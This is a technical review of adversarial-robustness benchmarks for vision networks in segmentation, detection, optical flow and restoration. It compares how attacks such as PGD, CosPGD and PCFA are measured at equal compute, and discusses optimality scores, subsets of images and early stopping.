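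Almost all the segmentation networks failed completely under ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255. CosPGD in particular brought nearly all of them close to 0% mIoU on all three datasets. The researchers call these attacks too strong for studying correlations, since differences between scores near zero are almost no help in judging which design is better.

About half of the segmentation attack runs used this limit. They support the conclusion that ordinary segmentation networks have no useful robustness to such attacks, but they can't show which backbone or architecture helps.

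The result also depends on which networks the researchers attack. Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks clearly separated adversarially trained networks at the same ε. SemSegBench covers such networks only in a table of figures from earlier papers, most of them measured after ten iterations. The table lists a UPerNet at 79.47% mIoU under attack and 75.20% without one, so one of these figures must be wrong. The CosPGD paper gives 44.46% under that attack.

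Under the ℓ2 limit, the networks' scores differed enough to compare them. The researchers found a strong correlation between clean performance and robustness in these tests, as networks with higher clean scores tended to keep more of their mIoU. SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones were robust to some extent.

The networks did better under ℓ2 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks, but this doesn't show that they resist ℓ2 attacks better, because the two limits allow very different amounts of change. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* gives the ℓ2 limit as 64, which presumably means 64/255, or about 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 64 on that scale would permit every perturbation that the ℓ∞ attack can make on a 512 × 512 image, so the networks could hardly have done better under the ℓ2 attack.

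A colour image of that size has 786,432 values. If an ℓ∞ attack changes each of them by the full 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of

(8/255) × √786,432 ≈ 27.8

This is about 111 times the ℓ2 limit. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 perturbation at this limit would change each value by only 0.07 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale, although an attack can concentrate it on fewer pixels. The ℓ2 tests may therefore have shown differences between the networks mainly because their perturbations were so much smaller.

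A smaller ε could make ℓ∞ tests informative too, but it would have to be very small for ordinary networks. The SegFormer in the Mask2Former check kept only 3.8% mIoU at 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. SemSegBench used only one ε for each norm in its main comparison, so it can't show the ε at which the networks begin to fail.

Worst-case scores make this problem more likely because a single very damaging test can bring every network close to zero. The same thing happened with DetecBench's score for image corruptions. The detectors did reasonably well on most corruptions but failed almost completely on a few, such as simulated fog and two kinds of motion blur. The lowest scores were so small that the researchers could conclude little from them.

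### Detectors that took too much computation to attack

In DetecBench, Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO had the highest scores on clean images and held up best under corruptions. The researchers write that it would be interesting to see how reliable these detectors are under attack, but that limited computing resources made those evaluations impossible.

The text contradicts itself about MM Grounding DINO. Earlier in the same section, it lists this detector among those that perform well on clean images and are reliable under attack, but it doesn't say the same there about Co-DETR. The safest reading is that Co-DETR lacks at least some attack results, while the status of MM Grounding DINO is unclear.

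Co-DETR took so much computation that the researchers also skipped two tests of video compression, even though these need no gradients and would have taken far less computation than an attack. MS-COCO has 5,000 validation images, so running BIM and PGD for 20 iterations each takes 200,000 gradient evaluations per detector. If each evaluation took one second, attacking one detector would take about 56 hours on a single GPU.

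Leaving out the best detectors could also affect one of DetecBench's main findings. DetecBench first describes a weak positive correlation between clean performance and robustness to attacks, then concludes that there is none. A correlation is harder to detect when the networks with the highest clean performance are missing. Testing Co-DETR would make the correlation look stronger if it proved unusually robust, or better support the conclusion that there is none if it failed like the others.

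### FlowBench and DispBench

FlowBench tested 57 trained optical flow models and found that those with state-of-the-art accuracy on standard benchmarks consistently lack reliability and the ability to generalise. Schmalfuss and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after testing five networks.

DispBench's appendix suggests how much GPU memory the FlowBench attacks required. The appendix, which acknowledges a close similarity to the FlowBench paper, lists three networks that needed GPUs with 80 GB of memory: MS-RAFT+, FlowFormer and FlowFormer++. All three estimate optical flow, and none is among DispBench's own four architectures, so the passage very probably describes FlowBench. The memory requirement is also consistent with Bargatin and colleagues' finding that FlowFormer runs out of memory on a 24 GB GPU even when only predicting flow on full-HD frames.

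The same appendix mentions PCFA and "adversarial weather", which optimises artificial weather effects such as snowflakes. DispBench supports neither attack, so these mentions are probably also left over from FlowBench. If so, FlowBench's nine attacks differ widely in how much compute they need and in the kind of change they make. PCFA is especially demanding. By the earlier estimate, one full run with RAFT on Sintel takes about 44 hours, so running it on 57 models at that speed would take about 2,500 GPU-hours for that dataset alone.

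*Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), which proposes another benchmark of image corruptions, points out that FlowBench doesn't include frame pairs in which the two frames have different corruptions. Such pairs matter because a flow network has to match points between frames, which is harder if, for example, only one frame is blurred. The criticism applies less to white-box attacks, since an attack like PCFA calculates a different perturbation for each frame.

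DispBench is much smaller, especially in its attack results. Agnihotri and colleagues include software for FGSM, BIM, PGD, APGD and CosPGD, but publish attack results only for the driving dataset KITTI 2015. Two of the four architectures, GWCNet and STTR, had public weights for that dataset, and the team lacked the resources to train the others. The results therefore cover at most ten network-attack pairs, all under the same ℓ∞ limit.

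The missing weights matter because results from one dataset may not hold on another. On KITTI, STTR was less robust than GWCNet to all the corruptions. On the synthetic dataset FlyingThings3D, STTR was clearly worse mainly under weather effects. Agnihotri and colleagues found no correlation between the results on the two datasets. Two networks are too few to establish a general rule, but SemSegBench also found that robustness to ℓ2 attacks was only weakly correlated between ADE20K and Cityscapes, while clean scores were highly correlated. Clean results seem to carry over between datasets better than robustness does, although they take the least compute to measure again.

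The DispBench team also had to write its code from scratch, while SemSegBench and DetecBench build on two large open-source libraries that provide many networks and their weights in a common format. The number of networks in a benchmark can therefore depend on available software as well as GPU time.

### No large benchmark for restoration

Image restoration seems to have no benchmark like these. As far as we can tell, no paper from 2025 or 2026 compares white-box attacks across dozens of restoration networks and several datasets, so the evidence comes from much smaller studies.

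The CosPGD experiments on deblurring and denoising are among the most useful because they compare several attacks, but they cover only three architectures. Hotegni and colleagues tested more recent restoration methods, but they used a black-box attack and different images and scores, so the two sets of results can't be combined.

Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues also studied the vulnerability of restoration transformers in 2023. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* cites that small restoration study among its reasons for stopping at 20 iterations on segmentation and detection. In the CosPGD experiments, however, the deblurring scores of Restormer and the Baseline network were still falling at 20 iterations.

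The size of a restoration benchmark would also depend on which kinds of damage it includes. Blur, noise, rain and haze need different datasets, and a network usually has separate weights for each. Testing 20 architectures on all four could therefore require 80 trained models, slightly more than SemSegBench has. Three attacks under two norms would bring the total to 480 runs, with only one dataset for each kind of damage.

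The benchmark with the broadest range of tasks, by Oei and colleagues, covers optical flow, scene flow and stereo but tests only corruptions. It keeps them consistent over time, between the two cameras and with depth, so fog, for example, looks thicker on distant objects.

### Networks ranked, attacks barely compared

The large benchmarks are designed to compare networks. They run the same few attacks on many architectures, combine the results into a worst-case score, and look for patterns by backbone, size or clean accuracy. Their main conclusions are therefore about differences between networks, such as the finding that transformer backbones are more robust to image corruptions than most convolutional ones.

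SemSegBench also gives some information about the attacks, because it publishes separate results for PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. Under the ℓ∞ limit, CosPGD reduced nearly all the networks' scores to zero within 20 iterations, which supports the claim that it is a strong attack on ordinary segmentation networks. But the comparison covers only one iteration count and one ε for each norm. It can't show which attack would be strongest with five iterations or 300, or whether the ranking would change on adversarially trained networks.

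The correlations between attacks don't answer this question either. Except for CosPGD under the ℓ∞ limit, the scores under different attacks were strongly correlated across networks. The networks therefore rank in a similar order under these attacks, but one attack could still be much stronger than another. Suppose attack A leaves three networks with 30%, 20% and 10% mIoU, while attack B leaves them with 15%, 10% and 5%. The scores are perfectly correlated, but attack B leaves each network with half the mIoU.

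The ℓ2 rankings are probably the most informative part of SemSegBench for someone choosing between existing segmentation networks, although they apply only to very small perturbations. Someone choosing an attack would still need a test that gives every attack the same amount of computation, because none of the published rankings replaces one.

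## Comparing attacks at equal compute

Researchers usually try to give two attacks the same amount of computation by running both for the same number of iterations, often 20. This works for PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, because each iteration takes one gradient evaluation. But an attack that does more work per iteration can take ten times as much computation over the same 20 iterations.

### What one PCFA step costs

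PCFA, the optical flow attack, updates its perturbation with the optimiser L-BFGS. In PyTorch's *LBFGS*, each call to the step function runs an inner loop that by default makes up to 20 updates and evaluates the network up to 25 times. Schmalfuss and colleagues report ten backward passes per PCFA step, so they presumably set a limit below the default.

Agnihotri and colleagues gave CosPGD and PCFA 20 steps each and found similar results. But if they ran PCFA with its usual settings, it used about 200 gradient evaluations per frame pair, compared with 20 for CosPGD. At the speed measured for RAFT on KITTI, PCFA would take nearly three hours and CosPGD about 20 minutes.

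CosPGD did as much damage as PCFA with a tenth of the computation, so the tie is more favourable to CosPGD than it looks. But PCFA may have come close to its final result after only a few steps, in which case most of its 200 gradient evaluations made little difference. Running PCFA for two steps would compare the attacks at 20 gradient evaluations, and running CosPGD for 200 iterations would compare them at 200.

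Schmalfuss and colleagues' comparison with I-FGSM is also unequal, but in PCFA's favour. I-FGSM ran for 10 to 25 steps with one backward pass each, so PCFA used 8 to 20 times as many backward passes. Running I-FGSM for longer wouldn't make the comparison fair. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that it stays within its limit, ε, by stopping before its steps can add up to more. With the settings in their published code, 20 steps of 0.00025 add up to exactly the limit of 0.005. To match PCFA's 200 backward passes under the same limit, I-FGSM would need steps a tenth the size, or a projection like PGD's.

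L-BFGS also needs extra memory to store a history of earlier steps, which PGD doesn't keep. A count of passes doesn't include this memory. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default settings require memory for 101 additional copies of the values being optimised. For two colour frames of 1248 × 376 pixels, one copy takes about 11 MB and all 101 take about 1.1 GB. For two full-HD frames, the total is about 5 GB.

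### Choosing a unit

Each common unit of cost leaves out something that can matter in a comparison:

| Unit | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | Length of a run for attacks with the same kind of update | Extra passes per iteration, restarts, searches for settings |
| Forward and backward passes | How often an attack uses the network | Size of the network, passes through only part of it |
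| Floating-point operations | Amount of arithmetic, including the effect of network size | Time spent moving data, idle processors |
| Seconds on a named GPU | How long the user waits | Whether the attack, its code or the batch size is responsible |
| Peak memory | Whether the run fits on a GPU | How long the run takes |

Schmalfuss and colleagues count backward passes because the running time in their experiments depends mainly on the flow network. This is reasonable when every attack targets the same network, but less so when some attacks save computation within a pass. If an attack computes gradients through only the last four of RAFT's 32 updates, its backward pass would count the same as a full one, although it requires much less computation.

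Counting floating-point operations would reflect that attack's saving, but running time doesn't depend only on the number of operations, as Bhatia and Dangel's test on DeepLabV3 showed. Peak memory is even less useful by itself, because an attack can reduce it by using smaller batches or recomputation, which take longer.

Forward and backward passes, listed separately, are probably the best main unit for comparing attacks on the same network. Running time and peak memory are also useful if the researchers name the GPU, batch size and code version.

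### Two earlier designs

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks and defences for image classifiers using two robustness curves instead of a single score. A later paper from the same group, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), describes such curves as a way to compare networks at different noise levels. *RoBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) lists the 2019 benchmark's measure as success rate against a budget, either perturbation size or number of queries. Plotting an attack's success against the number of queries it uses is therefore an old idea. However, the 2019 benchmark used more than ten attacks, and the table of running times in *RoBIC* lists its time only as too long.

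RoBIC was designed to be fast enough for large images. It uses one white-box and one black-box attack and reports the half-distortion, the perturbation size that cuts a network's accuracy to half its clean value. Maho and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly exponentially as the perturbation size D grows:

accuracy(D) = clean accuracy × e^(−λD), so half-distortion = ln 2 / λ

D is the root mean square change on the 0–255 brightness scale. Under the white-box attack, an ordinary ResNet50 had a half-distortion of 0.10 and an adversarially trained one had 2.56.

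To choose the white-box attack, Maho and colleagues plotted half-distortion against computation for three candidates, including PGD and BP. All three reached the same value given enough computation, and BP needed the least. This is good evidence for using BP, because the slower attacks found nothing better with more time. But the curves come from a single EfficientNet, and BP might do less well on another network.

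On an adversarially trained ResNet50, RoBIC took 43 seconds per ImageNet image, while a benchmark with 11 attacks took 200. RoBIC was only slightly faster than RobustBench, which runs the four attacks in AutoAttack and took 48 seconds.

*RobustBench*, rather than either of these designs, became the standard for ranking image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) designed it to measure robustness as accurately as possible "within a reasonable computational budget". It runs the same attacks on every network, so it can't show which attack is best. AttackBench was built to compare attacks.

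### How AttackBench measures an attack

Cinà and colleagues collected the 102 implementations in AttackBench from the attacks' original code and from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust. The implementations cover four norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. That makes 650 experiments, although the paper reports 815.

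Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. For an attack like PGD, this is 1,000 iterations. The benchmark enforces the limit without changing the attack's code:

1. Wrap the network in software that counts the passes for each image.
2. Save the smallest successful perturbation found so far, since many attacks return their last perturbation even if an earlier one was better.
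3. Once an image has used 2,000 passes, return the correct class and a gradient of zero. The attack can keep running without an error, but it makes no further progress.
4. Record the size of the best perturbation and the number of passes used.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. PGD looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given ε, so AttackBench has to search for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure. If PGD fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, the smallest successful ε lies between 4/255 and 8/255, and each remaining run halves that interval. The search's ten runs share one compute budget, so each gets only about 100 iterations.

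The results give a curve of accuracy against ε. AttackBench compares the area under this curve with the area under the best curve, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image:

optimality = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here, *a* is the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the point where the best curve reaches zero. An attack's final score is its average optimality over the networks.

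In an invented example, a model classifies four images correctly before the attack. The smallest successful perturbations that any attack has found are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255, so ε₀ is 4. Attack A needs 1, 2, 4 and 6. The area under a curve is the average of these sizes, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so it is 2.5 for the best curve and 2.75 for A. A's optimality is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or about 83%.

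A score of 100% would mean the attack matched the best result for every image, though an untested attack might still find smaller perturbations. New attacks are easy to add without rerunning the old ones because the benchmark stores the earlier results.

### Rankings and running times

Among the ℓ∞ attacks, a targeted version of APGD ranked first on CIFAR-10 (97.6%) and ImageNet (99.2%). Under ℓ0, σ-zero led by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2, DDN and APGD both scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, although PGD and CosPGD normally do.

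The table shows some of the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. PDPGD and DeepFool both look for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Attack and library | Optimality | Forward + backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original or AdvLib | 97.5% | 775 + 755 | 711.5 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 94.6% | 999 + 989 | 692.3 |
| PDPGD, AdvLib | 90.8% | 992 + 992 | 284.6 |
| APGD, ART | 77.5% | 1,037 + 504 | 390.0 |
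| FGSM, several libraries | 62.9% | 40 + 20 | 7.9 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 46.8% | 129 + 128 | 64.1 |

AttackBench gives every attack the same upper limit on passes, but attacks that finish early use far fewer. FGSM, which ranks near the bottom, used only about 3% as many passes as PDPGD. The ranking can't show how PDPGD would do if it also had to stop after 60 passes.

The running times depend heavily on the software. BIM and PDPGD used almost the same number of passes, but BIM took 2.4 times as long. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time instead of 128, PDPGD was the slower attack, at 12.4 seconds against 10.2 for BIM. A likely reason is that only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε, so Foolbox's BIM would lose much of the benefit of large batches when searching for the smallest ε. Attacks on large photographs often have to use small batches, so a ranking by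 running time on CIFAR-10 may not apply to them.

Dividing the seconds by the passes would give a misleading time per pass. In the ℓ0 results, which the paper also lists separately for each network, the pass counts are averages over all five networks, but the times are those of the slowest one. One ℓ0 attack took 3.4 seconds on the fastest network and 278.8 seconds on the slowest, though it used about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes on each.

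### One attack in several versions

Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and only about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute the difference to restarts: ART starts APGD from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of passes before it can try smaller values of ε. The ART version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images when the perturbation could be any size. Its low score therefore reflects its default settings under the limit on passes, and it may still be a good attack at a single fixed ε.

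On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% under ℓ∞ and AdvLib's version scored 97%. Under ℓ2, the gap was slightly larger, at 36.2% against 95.9%. The original code uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss.

The number of passes per iteration can vary even between implementations of the same attack. In the ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, ART's DeepFool used 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes, about five backward passes for each forward one. Foolbox's used 256 forward and 255 backward passes. Comparing implementations at equal iterations could therefore be unfair.

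Cinà and colleagues describe three errors that make attack implementations crash, including one in TorchAttacks that occurs when an image's label equals the number of classes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* advises researchers to check an implementation carefully before using it to test a network. Implementation also matters in segmentation, where CosPGD was far weaker with a sigmoid than with softmax.

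### An optimality score for dense prediction

AttackBench covers only image classification, where the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each image is enough to draw the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. If that smallest size is 3/255, the prediction counts as correct below it and wrong above it. A segmentation network might mislabel 10% of the pixels at 1/255 and 60% at 3/255, so one number per image can't describe the damage at every size.

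One solution is to set a threshold, such as 10% pixel accuracy, and count an image as broken once it falls below that. AttackBench's method would then work almost unchanged. But an attack that quickly brought every image down to 15% would get no credit, and another threshold could change the ranking.

A better solution is to measure the damage at several values of ε. AttackBench's formula already compares the areas above two curves, so it can be rewritten as

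optimality = total damage by this attack / total of the greatest known damage

with both totals taken over the same, evenly spaced values of ε. For segmentation, damage is the fall in mIoU. For optical flow and restoration, it can be the increase in end-point error or mean squared error.

Suppose the greatest known damage to a segmentation network is 30, 60 and 76 points of mIoU at three increasing values of ε, and attack A causes 20, 55 and 76. A's optimality is 151/166, or 91%. Testing only at the largest ε would show no difference between A and the best known result.

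The change has some disadvantages. Testing three values of ε may require three attacks on every image. For optical flow, the range of ε also has to be fixed in advance, because the error has no upper limit and so the best curve has no natural end. Taking the most damaging result for each image works for end-point error, mean squared error and image-wise mIoU, but not always for class-wise mIoU.

AttackBench's limit on passes would also be hard to use for segmentation and optical flow. At the speeds Agnihotri and colleagues measured, 1,000 gradient evaluations per image would take about 60 hours for UNet on PASCAL VOC and about nine days for RAFT on Sintel. A limit of 100 would reduce UNet's time to about six hours per attack at each ε.

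### When two attacks change places

AttackBench varies ε but keeps the limit on computation fixed. An attack that makes fast early progress can lose its lead in a longer run, so a comparison also needs several amounts of computation. The following invented example gives the mIoU that remains after two attacks on the same segmentation network:

| Gradient evaluations per image | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
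|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 31% | 27% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Attack B | 62% | 48% | 33% | 22% | 15% | 12% |

Attack A is clearly stronger at 20 gradient evaluations and attack B at 80. A paper that tested only at 20 could therefore rank them in the opposite order from a paper that tested only at 80.

The unit used to measure compute can also change which attack looks stronger. If an iteration takes one gradient evaluation for A and two for B, then after 20 iterations each, A is at 27% and B is at 22%. B's lower score makes it look stronger, but it used twice as much computation. With 20 gradient evaluations each, A leads by six points, at 27% to B's 33%.

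The curves also show how much computation each attack needs for a given result. A gets below 30% within 20 evaluations, while B needs between 20 and 40. Only B gets below 20%, which takes between 40 and 80 evaluations. A might suit someone who wants to expose an undefended network quickly, but B would be better for testing a defence.

At 160 evaluations, the table may be unfair to A, which gains almost nothing after the first 40. A could instead run eight times from different starting points, with 20 evaluations each, and keep the most damaging result for each image. If this brought mIoU below 25%, it would use the same computation better. A fair comparison at a large budget should therefore let each attack split its evaluations between longer runs and restarts, with the split chosen on images not used in the comparison.

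Agnihotri and colleagues' results contain a real but much smaller crossing. On the adversarially trained UPerNet at ε = 8/255, CosPGD is slightly ahead of SegPGD after 30 iterations and slightly behind after 50. Differences this small could be due to chance, so a crossing doesn't mean much unless the attacks are run with several random seeds.

Such curves take less computation than six full-length runs. With PGD, one run of 160 iterations provides all six results. SegPGD needs a separate run for each length, but these runs total only 315 gradient evaluations, slightly less than twice the longest run.

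## Cutting the number and length of runs

A comparison with several attacks, values of ε and random seeds can easily take more GPU time than a team has. The team can save time by attacking fewer images, stopping unpromising runs early, testing fewer settings or reusing published results. Any of these can change which attack or network ranks first.

### Fewer images

Attacking 500 of PASCAL VOC's 1,449 validation images takes about a third as many gradient evaluations as attacking all of them. Subsets are common in image classification. Maho and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images for their benchmark, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm.

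Suppose an attack fools a classifier on a share p of n randomly chosen images. The 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a measured rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±6.2 for 250. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

A comparison of two attacks can be much more precise if both attack the same images. Say attack A fools 500 of 1,000 images and attack B fools 530. On two separate sets of images, the difference of 3 points would have an interval of ±4.4 and could easily be due to chance. On the same set, both attacks succeed or both fail on most images, and only the remaining ones affect the difference. If b is the number of images that only B fools and c the number that only A fools, the interval is

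(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 50 and c = 20, that is 3 points ±1.6, so B is clearly stronger.

These formulas don't apply to class-wise mIoU, because it isn't an average over images. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the images:

1. For every image and class, save the number of pixels in the intersection and in the union.
2. Draw n images at random from the n tested ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
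3. Add up the counts and compute mIoU. To compare two attacks, use the same draw for both and take the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give the interval.

The bootstrap requires no new attacks because it only adds up stored counts. Its result can vary a lot between resamples. For example, if the intersection and union for one class are 80/100, 0/50 and 10/40 pixels in three images, the overlap is 90/190, or 47%. Drawing the first image twice and the third once gives 71%, while drawing the second twice and the third once gives 7%.

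Rare classes limit how small a subset can be. A class that appears in 2% of images is missing from about 13% of random subsets of 100, and resampling such a subset can't reveal errors on the missing class. ADE20K has 150 classes and only 2,000 validation images, so a small subset could easily miss some classes. Cityscapes has 500 validation images, so there is little to cut.

With end-point error, a few extreme values can dominate the average. Suppose an attack on 1,000 frame pairs produces an error of 5 pixels on 990 of them and 200 pixels on the other ten. The average is 6.95 pixels. If the attack is run on only 100 of these pairs, chosen at random, there is about a 35% chance that none are extreme and the average is 5 pixels, and about a 7% chance that three or more are extreme and the average is at least 10.85 pixels. It helps to also report the median, or a distribution like the one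 Agnihotri and colleagues plot for RAFT, which shows how many pixels end up within a given distance of the target.

Frames from the same video resemble one another, so 1,000 Sintel pairs contain less information than 1,000 unrelated pairs, and using every tenth pair should lose less precision than the formula suggests. The bootstrap should resample whole scenes, because treating similar frames as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

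No published study seems to have checked how small a subset of images can be before the ranking of attacks on segmentation, optical flow or restoration changes. The statistics apply to any task, but the right subset size depends on how much the images differ.

### Dropping weak settings early

Staged selection, also called successive halving, starts many settings with short runs and continues only the best ones. Suppose a team is looking for the strongest of 16 settings, such as four losses with four step sizes each. The costs are in gradient evaluations per image:

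| Stage | Settings | Iterations | Cost if each stage starts afresh | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | | 320 | 200 |

Running all 16 settings for 40 iterations would take 640.

PGD and CosPGD with a fixed step size can resume from a saved perturbation, but SegPGD can do so only if its schedule covers all 40 iterations from the start. Scionis and colleagues similarly ran each attack once for 500 steps and recorded its progress every ten passes, so a single run supplied the results for every smaller budget.

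Staged selection fails if the attack that would end up strongest starts slowly. For example, an attack that leaves 62% mIoU after five iterations and 22% after 40 would be dropped in the first stage if eight others had reached 40% after five iterations, even if none of them ever got below 26%. Such reversals do occur, since SegPGD overtook CosPGD late on an adversarially trained network, although that reversal was small.

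*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of images instead of the number of iterations. It tests all candidate attacks on a small subset of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats this until one candidate is left. With 64 candidates and 100 images at the start, the three rounds take 6,400, 3,200 and 1,600 attacks on single images, or 11,200 in total. Testing every candidate on 1,000 images would take 64,000. Each attack runs to completion, so one that starts slowly is not at a disadvantage, but a good attack can do badly on the small first subset by chance and be eliminated.

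With so few images, several attacks may succeed on exactly the same number, so Yao and colleagues used the loss as a tie-breaker. After choosing one attack, they searched for the next using only the images the first had failed on. They tested their tool on 24 defences for image classifiers. On ten of them, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it was about as strong or slightly stronger. These results are for the whole search, which also modified parts of the defended networks, so they don't show how much choosing attacks in stages contributed.

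Combining the two approaches can guard against the weaknesses of each. Before staged selection on 1,000 images, a team could run all 16 settings for the full 40 iterations on 50 images. This takes 32,000 gradient evaluations, a tenth of the 320,000 needed for the staged selection. The team would then keep the two settings with the best final results on these images in the selection until the last stage, whatever their early scores. If each stage resumes runs from where they stopped, keeping these two settings adds at most 70 evaluations per image.

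The team could also pick two of the 14 dropped settings at random and run them to the end. If one of the 14 was actually the best, this check has only a one in seven chance of finding it. But if the same mistake occurs on each of 20 networks, the chance of finding it at least once is about 95%. No published work seems to have tried staged selection on dense prediction, so such checks would be worth the extra compute.

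### Choosing attacks once for many networks

A search for strong attacks saves more computation if the attacks it finds also work on networks outside the search. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* deliberately builds its attack sets on older, weaker defences and tests them on 45 leading ones. It also proves that, in the limit, its method needs at most four times the lowest possible expected number of iterations.

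Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks for a fixed budget of forward and backward passes per image. They start with an empty set and, at each step, give more passes to the attack that most narrows the gap between the set's results and the best known results per added pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because they find little more after that.

They built the sets on 17 image classifiers and tested them on 13 others. Under ℓ∞, tripling the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average AttackBench optimality on the new classifiers only from 99.3% to 99.6%. Under ℓ2, the 4,000-pass set did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes per image for a single ε.

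The comparison may slightly disadvantage AutoAttack, which doesn't search for the smallest perturbation. Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where accuracy falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above the true curve and make the attack look weaker. This could matter because some of the reported differences are only a tenth of a point.

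A similar set for dense prediction is plausible, but finding one would take a separate search. The best attack on a segmentation network depends on whether the network was trained adversarially, so the search would have to include networks trained both ways.

### When to stop attacking an image

AutoAttack saves a lot of computation by dropping each image once the classifier gets it wrong. If its first 100 iterations fool the classifier on 99% of the images, the other 1,800 gradient-based iterations run on at most 1% of them, and the average is no more than 118 iterations per image. If 60% of the images are still classified correctly after those 100 iterations, the average can be as high as 1,180. The saving is therefore smallest on robust networks, where long attacks matter most.

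*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) also stops attacking images that seem too hard and spends the iterations on the others. It used this method on 35 defences for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. The abandoned images count as correctly classified, so the final accuracy is still a valid upper bound. But stopping early can weaken an attack. Cinà and colleagues found that an attack called VFGA was very fast because it stopped early, but much less successful on more complex models.

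Segmentation needs another stopping rule, because an attack can fool part of an image. The attack DAG originally continued until every pixel was wrong. According to *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022), this rarely happened on Cityscapes even after hundreds of iterations, so DAG's published code stops at 99%. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) turns such a threshold into a search for the smallest perturbation δ:

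minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to (share of wrong pixels) ≥ μ

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* plots the results for thresholds of 90% and 99%. Stopping at a fixed pixel error is therefore an established method in segmentation, at least for attacks that search for the smallest perturbation.

The threshold also limits the error in pixel accuracy. If the attack stops on an image once 99% of its pixels are wrong, more iterations could lower that image's accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the same is true of the average over all images. The error in mIoU can be larger, because mIoU gives each class equal weight, however few pixels it covers. One percent of a 512 × 512 image is about 2,600 pixels, enough for a distant pedestrian. If those are the only pixels the network labels correctly, the class "person" can still have a perfect overlap in that image.

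For optical flow, any such threshold is a matter of convention. A targeted attack at least has a natural end, and could stop once 99% of the predictions are within one pixel of the target. In an untargeted attack on flow or restoration, the error can keep growing, so the attack could stop when the worst result so far changes very little, for example by less than 1% over 20 iterations. Checking this takes almost no extra time because the forward pass already produces the prediction.

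This rule would stop an attack too early if it stalls and then makes progress again. To measure the effect, a team could continue the attack on a random tenth of the stopped images. If the model's error on these images grows by another 4% on average, the reported error on the other stopped images is probably too low by a similar amount. The rule seems to be untested on flow and restoration. In any task, stopping saves GPU time only if new images replace the finished ones in the batch.

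### Fewer values of ε, attacks and datasets

SemSegBench's ℓ∞ tests could barely separate the networks because ε was too large for nearly all of them. A small pilot can prevent this. A team could run PGD for ten iterations on 50 images for each combination of four networks and five values of ε from 0.5/255 to 8/255. This takes 10,000 gradient evaluations, as many as one 20-iteration run on 500 images. A good ε is one at which a typical network loses about half its clean score, which leaves room for other networks to score clearly higher or lower.

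Ordinary and adversarially trained networks will probably need different values of ε. At 2/255, an ordinary SegFormer failed almost completely, while an adversarially trained UPerNet did well even at 4/255. The team should also choose ε before the main runs and on separate images. Otherwise it could pick the value that favours its own method.

One value of ε is rarely enough to rank defences. When Scionis and colleagues ranked image classifiers with AutoAttack at different values, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under ℓ∞. They saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross above the usual ε, so most of the ℓ∞ ranking changes presumably occur at smaller perturbations.

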